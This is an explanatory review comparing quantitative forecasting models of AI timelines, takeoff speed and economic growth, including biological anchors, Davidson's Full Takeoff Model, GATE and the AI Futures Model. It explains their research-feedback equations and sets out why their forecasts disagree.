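# Comparing quantitative models of AI timelines, takeoff and growth on shared inputs

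## What the models predict and how they can disagree

Quantitative models of AI progress turn assumptions about computing power, research effort and automation into forecasts. Some estimate the year AI will be able to do a certain kind of work. Others estimate how fast AI will improve after that, or how it will affect economic output. Economists, AI researchers and forecasting groups have built many of these models since 2020, and their results differ widely.

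Three results came out within eight weeks in the autumn of 2026. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI now speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens when a one-point rise in AI capability, on an index that combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent but has been rising. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studied much the same question with a different model, drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of the draws. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in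 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

So the answers are "not yet", "about even odds" and "next year", and it is hard to say how much they conflict. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is today from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Tadepalli extrapolated recent trends to the long run. Lifland and colleagues predicted when AI would reach a particular capability, but an AI could replace every researcher in a company without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. The answers therefore differ partly because they address different questions. The remaining difference could come from the numbers each team used or from the equations, and comparing the three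 papers is not enough to tell which.

### When, how fast, and how much output

A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a stated capability. A takeoff model forecasts how quickly AI moves from one high capability level to a much higher one. A growth model is a set of equations linking research, technology, labour, capital and output over time, and most readers use it for its projected path of GDP.

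One piece of software can do more than one of these jobs. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will be able to replace all the human coders at a leading AI company, a milestone called the Automated Coder (AC). The same simulation then continues to superintelligence. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26 percent chance that getting from AC to superintelligence takes less than a year. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links computing power and algorithms to automation, automation to output, and output back to investment in AI.

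A forecast can be fast on one of timelines, takeoff and growth without being fast on the others. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists considered a world in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The median economist still forecast US growth of only about 3.5 percent a year. That figure is a judgment about a scenario, not the output of a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does use a model, and in its extreme scenario growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. Hardly any of that growth comes from faster research, which raises labour productivity by well under one percent, so the scenario involves almost no takeoff.

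Shorter timelines also do not necessarily mean a faster takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, runs in which the early milestones arrive sooner tend to have faster takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders, doubts that this holds in general, because if the milestones arrive late, a lot of computing power will have accumulated by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

### Effective compute and the standard research equation

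Many timeline and takeoff models measure progress in effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Suppose that a developer in 2026 also uses 1,000 times as much physical computation as a developer did in 2019. Effective compute has then grown by

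1,000 × 700 = 700,000 times.

With 2019 software, the developer would have needed 700,000 times the original computation to get the same result. A timeline model can set a threshold in this unit and estimate when the product crosses it, regardless of whether chips or algorithms contributed more. The multiplication is a simplification, because the factor of 700 applies to one modest target. Cunningham and colleagues caution that a fuller account would allow for practical abilities and for gains that depend on the scale of training.

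"Effective compute" also has a second meaning. Tadepalli uses it for the computation that runs AI researchers multiplied by the research each unit yields. This is measured in researcher-equivalents, so a series of figures for training can't be used in its place.

Software efficiency improves because somebody does research on it. The usual way to write this down goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, and Tadepalli gives it as

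dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is the research effort at that moment, from people, AI systems or both, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since teams working in parallel often try the same thing. With λ = 0.5, doubling R makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

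The exponent β, which is above 0, stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives a growth rate of δ R^λ A^(−β). As A rises this falls, unless R rises too. If β = 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate. If λ is also 0.5, keeping growth steady takes four times the research effort for each doubling. (These values are for illustration.)

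When AI does the research, the simplest version of the model holds physical compute fixed and assumes that R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if β is larger. Much of the argument about takeoff is over which is larger and whether R would rise in proportion to A. Tadepalli thinks it would not, because research consists of many tasks, and the ones AI cannot yet do hold back the rest, however many copies of the AI are running.

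### Four reasons for two forecasts to differ

An input is a number or time series given to a model, such as the yearly growth of compute or a value for β. Uncertainty about inputs is called parametric uncertainty. A model's structure is its equations and the quantities it includes or leaves out, and uncertainty about structure is called structural uncertainty. Forecasters can also disagree for reasons outside the model, because they choose to forecast different things or do different things with the result.

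- Different milestones: in a survey of AI researchers that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
- Different inputs: Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, takes one theorem and one list of tasks and gets productivity gains about 16 times apart, depending on whether the speed-up per task comes from lab experiments (1.2 to 1.6 times) or from usage data (9 to 12 times).
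- Different equations: the growth model of Korinek and colleagues leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce the explosive growth possible in another 2026 model that Korinek also co-wrote.
- Judgment added after the run: with Lifland's settings the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030, and Lifland's own forecast was mid 2032.

Milestones come with conditions that are easy to miss. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the Automated Coder assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects regulation to slow development could accept every equation and number in their model and still forecast a later year.

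The same update shows that forecasters who use the same model can still disagree. Its three authors all used the AI Futures Model, and their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Different inputs may not explain all of this 26-month spread, because these are all-things-considered forecasts, which can include each author's adjustments to the model's output.

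Forecasters often make such adjustments to correct for limitations in a model's structure. Lifland gave the later date because the model may contain unknown mistakes and does not represent possible shortages of training data. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the other direction, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. A comparison of only the final forecasts therefore includes these adjustments as well as the models' results.

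The line between input and structure can be unclear. The AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The group says it had not noticed this assumption, which amounts to setting β to zero in the research equation. The later fix can fairly be described as either a new number or a new equation, and a comparison has to choose one description before it can say how much of a gap is due to inputs and how much to structure.

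*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which economics-inspired models have neglected. Including it makes growth to infinity by a finite date harder to reach, because that time must then shrink rapidly towards zero. Users cannot adjust this time in a model that leaves it out.

Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines, but that a substantial part remains when people share the same definitions and information. People who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

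### Why a table of dates is not an intercomparison

In a model intercomparison, researchers run several models through the same specified experiments and record the same outputs from each. The organisers fix the milestone and the conditions. They also harmonise the inputs, so that each input has the same meaning, units and values (or probability distribution) in every model. Any remaining differences in the outputs must then come from the models' structure. The practice is well established in climate economics.

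Most of what passes for comparison in AI forecasting is a table of headline results. The research group Epoch AI drew up a careful one in its literature review of AI timelines, which uses forecasts from around 2022. It covers five models, with weights that Epoch AI's staff assigned by how far they trusted each method:

| Model | What it works from | Median year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution, set against the compute developers will be able to afford | 2052 | 0.50 |
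| Semi-informative priors | The record of AI research so far, treated as a run of failed trials | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Economic doublings between past changes in how people produce things | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based | The share of necessary discoveries already made | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience | 2064 | 0.03 |

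The models forecast different events. The last row gives the date at which emulating a human brain becomes feasible, not when transformative AI arrives, and Epoch AI warns that the definitions vary across the other rows too. The models also have little in common to harmonise. For example, a count of past economic doublings has no counterpart in a model built on the computation that brains perform. Averaging the five models with the staff's weights gives a median of 2089, but Epoch AI notes that this figure is sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging.

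The review also lists judgment-based forecasts, with a combined median of 2045. Epoch AI could not tell why these were so much earlier. The forecasters might have rejected the models' methods, or they might have accepted a method but assumed different inputs, and the dates alone don't show which.

Economic forecasts are compared in the same way, with more room for error because their units differ. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) charts estimates that add between 0.1 and 30 percent to annual growth. It applies every rate to US GDP, although one source models world output and another covers productivity in 47 countries. It also describes Anton Korinek's highest scenario as 25 times Daron Acemoglu's estimate, dividing 18 percent by 0.71 percent, but the 18 percent is growth in a single year and the 0.71 percent is a gain over ten years. Ten years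 of growth at 18 percent would multiply output more than fivefold, a gain roughly 600 times Acemoglu's.

According to Epoch AI, which built GATE, a range of standard growth models produce explosive growth because AI labour can accumulate much faster than human labour. When models agree because they share a mechanism, their results are not independent pieces of evidence.

As of December 2026, no published study has run the main models of AI timelines, takeoff and growth on fully harmonised inputs. Sarma and colleagues have called for independent testing of these models, comparable to that of climate models. Only partial comparisons exist so far. Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the inputs that tournament forecasters expected with the defaults in an Epoch AI model, but not the equations. The top forecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude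 a year, while Epoch AI used 0.21 to 0.65, so the ranges do not overlap.

Korinek and colleagues also use a single set of equations, with three sets of inputs chosen to roughly match the spread of published forecasts. GDP in 2030 comes out 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so inputs alone can produce a spread that wide. This doesn't show that the original forecasters disagreed because of their inputs, since many of them used other equations.

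The November update by Lifland and colleagues comes closer to comparing models on a shared milestone. It applied several methods to one event, the arrival of an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. However, the methods did not all use the same data. One extended the trend in workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Another extended the trend in the share of research tasks automated at the AI company Anthropic. The earliest date came from the AI Futures Model, restricted to runs in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, a figure the group derived from a report by the evaluation nonprofit METR. The spread of more than a year therefore reflects differences in both equations and evidence.

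## The models that forecast from computing power

One way to forecast AI is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system of a given ability, and when a developer will be able to afford it. This method predates modern AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the processing speed of the brain and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, at 2028. The AI Futures Project, which collected these predictions, thinks the method has done surprisingly well compared with what most people expected at the time, although Moravec's first date was clearly wrong.

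Four models since 2020 have developed the method, and the later ones took parts from the earlier ones.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Its core has three inputs, as Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023):

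- The training requirement is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra based it on the computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a wide probability distribution that allows for the chance that no amount would be enough.
- Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement at a steady exponential rate.
- The largest training run grows as chips improve and developers spend more.

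The forecast is the year in which the largest run overtakes the falling requirement. If F is the requirement with a fixed set of algorithms, C is the size of the largest run today, and effective compute grows by a factor of k each year, the wait in years is

log(F/C) / log k.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's median requirement as 10^35 FLOP and GPT-4's training compute as about 10^24, a gap of 11 orders of magnitude. At an illustrative growth rate of 2.5 times a year in effective compute, closing the gap would take about 28 years. At ten times a year, also an illustrative rate, it would take 11. The most conservative brain-based requirement Davidson mentions from Cotra's report, 10^38 FLOP, would add seven or eight years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. A thousandfold error in the biological estimate can therefore matter less than an error in the growth rate. The blogger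 nostalgebraist similarly complained that the whole elaborate report depends almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation.

Cotra's median date was about 2050. The model's biggest omission is any effect of AI on AI research. It assumes that algorithms and chips improve at the same steady rates whether or not AI is already doing much of the research, so its date is too late if AI speeds research up.

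Cotra moved the date to about 2040 two years later. In November 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which came out in January 2023, adds the missing feedback. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and it also forecasts how long the last stretch before AGI will take. Each simulated year goes through the same loop:

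1. Developers spend money on training runs, software research and hardware research. Spending grows at about its current rate until a "wakeup" year, when investors realise how much AI matters, and faster after that.
2. The standard research equation turns research effort into better software and better chips.
3. Larger training runs and better software raise effective compute.
4. Effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
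5. AI does its share of the tasks in software and hardware research, which adds to the research effort in step 2.

The fourth step needs a training requirement for every level of automation. Davidson estimates the requirement for AGI using the same approach as Cotra, with a median of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Another input, the effective-compute gap, is the ratio between the AGI requirement and the requirement for an AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. The model interpolates between these two requirements.

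Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, but values from 10 to a billion are possible, and the arguments for choosing among them are rough. One argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and a language model three times as big needs about ten times the training compute. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20 percent of human tasks, so a gap of ten might be enough. The argument for a larger gap is that AI is much better at some tasks than others. Extrapolating the scores of language models suggests that they will master some benchmarks with 10,000 times less computation than others, and tasks across the whole economy probably vary more than benchmarks do. Davidson points out that the chimpanzee comparison ignores this unevenness because it puts all intelligence on a single scale.

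The gap matters so much because it determines how much effective compute must grow during takeoff. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year once AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and possibly 100-fold. A 10,000-fold gap would take a little under six years to cross at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

#### How much AI speeds up research

Once AI can do everything a researcher can, the number of available researchers jumps. In a calculation that Astral Codex Ten quotes, 20,000 people currently take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years of work. If ideas have become harder to find and the next doubling after AGI needs 100 times as much work, it would take 4 million researcher-years. A company that trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training chips. Those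 copies would do the work in about two weeks (rounded up to about a month in the original).

That assumes 100 million copies can work side by side without duplicating effort or waiting for anything. The full model instead penalises parallel work and limits how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one research input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. Davidson's setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, and any value below 1 means that a shortage of one input limits what the others can achieve. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a project, all tasks count equally, and people put the same effort as before into the other half. With σ at 0.67, even unlimited AI labour would make the project only four times as productive.

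Before AGI, the effects are smaller. Davidson expects that when AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it will speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 if it has automated 20 percent of research tasks, and by 1.8 if it has automated 40 percent. These gains compound, and in simulations automation cuts the time AI takes to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in the economy by a factor of about 2.5.

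#### Dates and takeoff speeds

With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted AGI in about 2040, according to the AI Futures Project, but Astral Codex Ten gives 2043. Davidson also published probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. These probabilities are personal judgments that draw on the model, and Davidson warned that they were still changing.

| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, with AGI needing 10^31 FLOP |
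|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Measuring takeoff by tasks in AI research instead of the whole economy lowers Davidson's probability of a takeoff within a year from 25 to 10 percent, even though the expected course of AI is the same. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would be able to do 20 percent of research tasks before it could do 20 percent of all economic tasks. The economy-wide measure therefore starts later, when progress is faster. Anyone who compares takeoff speeds across models has to check which tasks each measure covers.

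The model measures what AI could readily do, which companies may be slower to adopt. Davidson thinks companies would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent, even if the abilities arrived within three. The model also doesn't allow for a sudden break in progress. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long expected a more abrupt takeoff, think someone might find an approach that works much better than deep learning, which would make calculations based on current training compute irrelevant.

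Some of its inputs are out of date. Davidson guessed that wakeup would come in about 2034, which Astral Codex Ten's review of the model already called far too conservative.

### GATE

In the Full Takeoff Model, the user sets how fast investment grows, whereas *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates investment within the model. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy, and investment in AI goes into chips, chip factories and research.

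The automation module uses compute to train bigger models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and to run more copies, which increases the amount of work AI does on each task. The requirement for full automation follows the same reasoning as Moravec's and Cotra's. Users also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly into the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force permanently, with no option in between.

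An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, choosing the path that gives the highest total value over time, with future consumption discounted. Spending a dollar on chips means giving up a dollar of consumption today in return for more output once AI has automated more work. The model adds adjustment costs for expanding compute and other capital quickly. It can also include an input that investment can't increase, such as land, which may limit growth even after AI has automated most labour.

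In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows in advance how much compute each level of automation will need, which real investors don't. Two optional additions make the behaviour more realistic. One makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do, so they revise their beliefs as results come in. The other makes them underinvest in research because some of the benefits go to other people. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to slow investment and automation, so investment probably rises too early in the basic version.

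GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with median inputs, according to the AI Futures Project. The model leaves out shortages of training data and productivity growth from research outside AI. Its list of tasks is fixed, so people can't move into new kinds of work that automation creates.

*Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE that Epoch AI published, raises different problems. The reviewer thought GATE described how money from automation pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did. But the reviewer could not see how it dealt with the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how returns to software research fall near its limits and whether very capable AI could build factories much faster. The reviewer thought GATE's assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and considered this a fatal flaw. The paper also did not separate the compute companies use for research experiments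 from what they use to train and run models, although the reviewer believed experiments took the largest share.

In one of the reviewer's tests, GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, which should be near the fast end of its range, was much slower than the reviewer's own median takeoff. The reviewer could not find out which inputs caused the difference and suspected that no setting would remove it, which would mean that it comes from the model's structure. The reviewer read for only about three hours and skipped some sections, so the test can't settle the matter. The AI Futures Project adds that the builders of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model don't claim to do a good job of modeling progress after AI research is fully automated. The objection therefore casts more doubt on GATE's results for the years after AGI than on its date for AGI.

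### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 drops the comparison with the brain because its builders think the performance of existing AI systems is now better evidence of how much effective compute it takes to fully automate coding. The model also describes research in more detail than GATE does.

In the model, an AI company improves its software by running experiments. Human or AI programmers write the code, chips run the experiments, and researchers decide what to try and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls this last skill "research taste". The computing power used for experiments, called experiment compute, is separate from the compute for the company's main training run.

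The computing power available for experiments limits how much a company gains from faster coding. According to the AI Futures Project, in the median case AI speeds up coding by a factor of 32 when the Automated Coder arrives. But the company can't run 32 times as many experiments on the same chips, so further increases in coding speed help less and less. Better research taste still helps, because it gets more out of each experiment.

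#### From coding to superintelligence

The same equations run throughout, but the builders divide the simulation into three stages. In the coding stage, growing compute, human labour and help from AI raise effective compute until it reaches the level AC requires. The original version set that level by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The result therefore depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this input alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The August 2026 revision also uses coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up coding) and company revenue.

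The next stage lasts from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers unnecessary. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, if taste improves quickly, or if a shortage of compute for experiments does not limit the gains from automated coding too much.

After SAR, AI does all the research on its own successors. The later milestones include Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than its date for SAR.

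#### The taste-only singularity

Takeoff in the model is fastest when improvements in taste alone can keep speeding up progress, without more compute or further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It is a narrow form of software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration through better software while physical compute stays fixed.

Whether it happens depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. In a simplified version, suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes AI's choice of experiments m times as valuable, and that the next tenfold increase needs h times as much research as the last one. The time for each step then changes by a factor of

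b = h/m.

If m is 2 and h is 1.4, then b is 0.7 and each step takes 30 percent less time than the one before. If h is 2.4, b is 1.2 and each step takes 20 percent longer. Suppose the first step takes six months. With b at 0.7, five steps take 17 months, and even an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. (In practice, progress would slow down as AI approached the limits of intelligence.) With b at 1.2, five steps take 45 months.

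The full model estimates b from the gap in value between top and median researchers' experiments, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, b was 1.2 in the median case, so there was no taste-only singularity. But b was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent.

How quickly research taste improves is the most important input for takeoff. Kokotajlo initially set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's value with Kokotajlo's other settings lengthens the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland later raised his value to 2.3 after seeing early results from an evaluation of AI's research taste.

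A fast takeoff can happen without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also lets compute grow and coding improve. However, the August revision made very fast takeoffs less likely. It simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm does not produce a better AI until someone trains a model with it.

The August revision did not fill the gaps that Lifland had adjusted for in December. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

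### Model output and adjusted forecasts

The table separates the model's output from the forecasts that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made after adjusting it.

| Forecast | Model output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025: median for AC | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025: median for AC | Late 2029 | Same median, wider range |
| Halstead, August 2026: chance of AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
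| Halstead, August 2026: chance of AC by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |
| November 2026: arrival of SAR | Median February 2027, counting only runs that fit new evidence | Likely during 2027 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's adjusted forecast gave a 10 percent chance that AC would arrive by mid 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030, largely because time horizons had been doubling faster than the two forecasters had assumed.

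A reader's comment quotes raw figures for August from the AI Futures Project's forecast page with Kokotajlo's settings. Based on coding uplift alone, the model's median was October 2027 for AC and November 2028 for SAR. AC had a 10 percent chance of arriving before November 2026 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after May 2031. Kokotajlo moved the model's combined forecast for AC only one month earlier. Halstead, who thought the model was too confident, shifted probability towards later dates.

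The November forecasts came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their figure for AI's contribution, 1.7 times, from these two estimates. Eighty percent of a doubling is about 1.7 times on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 times for the ends of METR's range, so the evidence is much less precise than the single figure suggests.

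Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. The February 2027 median for SAR comes only from the runs that matched that figure. When the group also required the runs to show AI speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the matching runs had.

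The February date is fragile because this filtering leaves only a small part of the model's original distribution, where the model may be wrong in ways that did not matter before. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had underestimated the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They do not rely on the filtered runs alone, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

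Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more research milestone, so any evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also moves the model's TED-AI forecast earlier. People who expect a later date often think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's estimate doesn't help settle that disagreement. Tadepalli also thinks growth in experiment compute probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI itself contributed a factor of less than 1.7, and the group filtered its runs on too high a number.

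### What the models inherited

The four models share much of their structure, and most of the changes concern a few components.

| Component | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the training requirement | The brain | The brain | The brain | Time horizons, later also uplift and revenue |
| Software progress | Fixed rate | Research equation | Research equation | Research equation with taste and experiment compute |
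| Growth of physical compute | Fixed trends | Spending and hardware research | Chosen by the planner | Time series supplied by the user |
| AI's effect on research | None | AI does a share of research tasks | Automation raises output and investment in research | AI automates coding, then taste |

The Full Takeoff Model adds a feedback that can only speed things up, so it should give an earlier date than biological anchors on the same inputs. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave 2043, which was earlier than Cotra's original 2052. But Cotra had by then moved to 2040, partly after reading Davidson's work, so biological anchors, which lacks the feedback, had the earlier date. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suspected that forecasters keep revising their inputs until the answer looks reasonable to them and their colleagues. If they do, some of the agreement among published dates comes from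 forecasters influencing each other.

New data, and not only better equations, had a lot to do with the shift in forecast dates for AGI from about 2050 to 2040 and then 2034. With updated inputs, the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, earlier than GATE's. The training requirements in those two models come from the same line of work, so their dates are not independent.

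The AI Futures Model is more independent, because an error in the brain estimates would not affect its date for AC. But like the other three, it places AI systems on a single scale of effective compute. In the August revision, its builders wrote that treating training compute as one number that determines capability was increasingly questionable. If an AI's abilities in coding, research and other work depend on different kinds of training, all four models could be wrong in the same direction.

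## The models of research feedback and economic growth

The compute-based models mostly forecast when AI will be able to do AI research. Another group of models, many of them by economists, assumes that ability and models what happens next. The simplest cover only AI software and hold the stock of chips fixed. Larger ones add chip research, research in other fields and the production of ordinary goods. Most models in this group give a condition for accelerating growth, and only a few predict dates.

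### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the work in AI software research and physical compute C stays the same. More efficient software then runs more AI researchers, so research effort is

R = C × A.

The standard research equation puts the growth rate of software efficiency at δ R^λ A^(−β). Substituting C × A for R gives

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Since δ and C are constant, g rises as software improves only if the exponent on A is positive, which requires λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1. This condition does not depend on C, so a larger fixed stock of chips makes progress faster from the start but cannot turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

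When r is above 1, software efficiency under the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/((λ−β)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If efficiency initially doubles every six months and λ exceeds β by 0.2, that time is 3.6 years. If λ exceeds β by only 0.1, it is 7.2 years. Real software would run into physical limits first. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

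*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, all the doublings fit into the first eight months. Progress speeds up if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

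The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly this happens also depends on λ, so models with the same r can give different speeds. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r−1)). With r at 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last if there is no duplicated effort (λ = 1), and 79 percent as long if λ is 0.5. If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency becomes infinite after 2.7 months with λ at 1 and after 4.8 months with λ at 0.5.

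### Estimating r from the past

People do most AI research for now, but the equation is the same. If their effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into growing r times as fast. So r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as evidence about AI software |
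|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Covers the cost of training systems, not running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not computation |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly unrelated to deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Mostly unrelated to deep learning |
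| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Uses US programming jobs and degrees to measure research effort |

The last estimate divides a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They give most weight to image recognition, where Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on computer vision and deep learning. That count does not capture changes in the average researcher's ability.

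Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates of r upwards. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might up to double r. New abilities, which efficiency measurements mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. These adjustments are informal. Without them, the range for image recognition includes values below and above 1, so the historical data alone do not establish that r is above the threshold.

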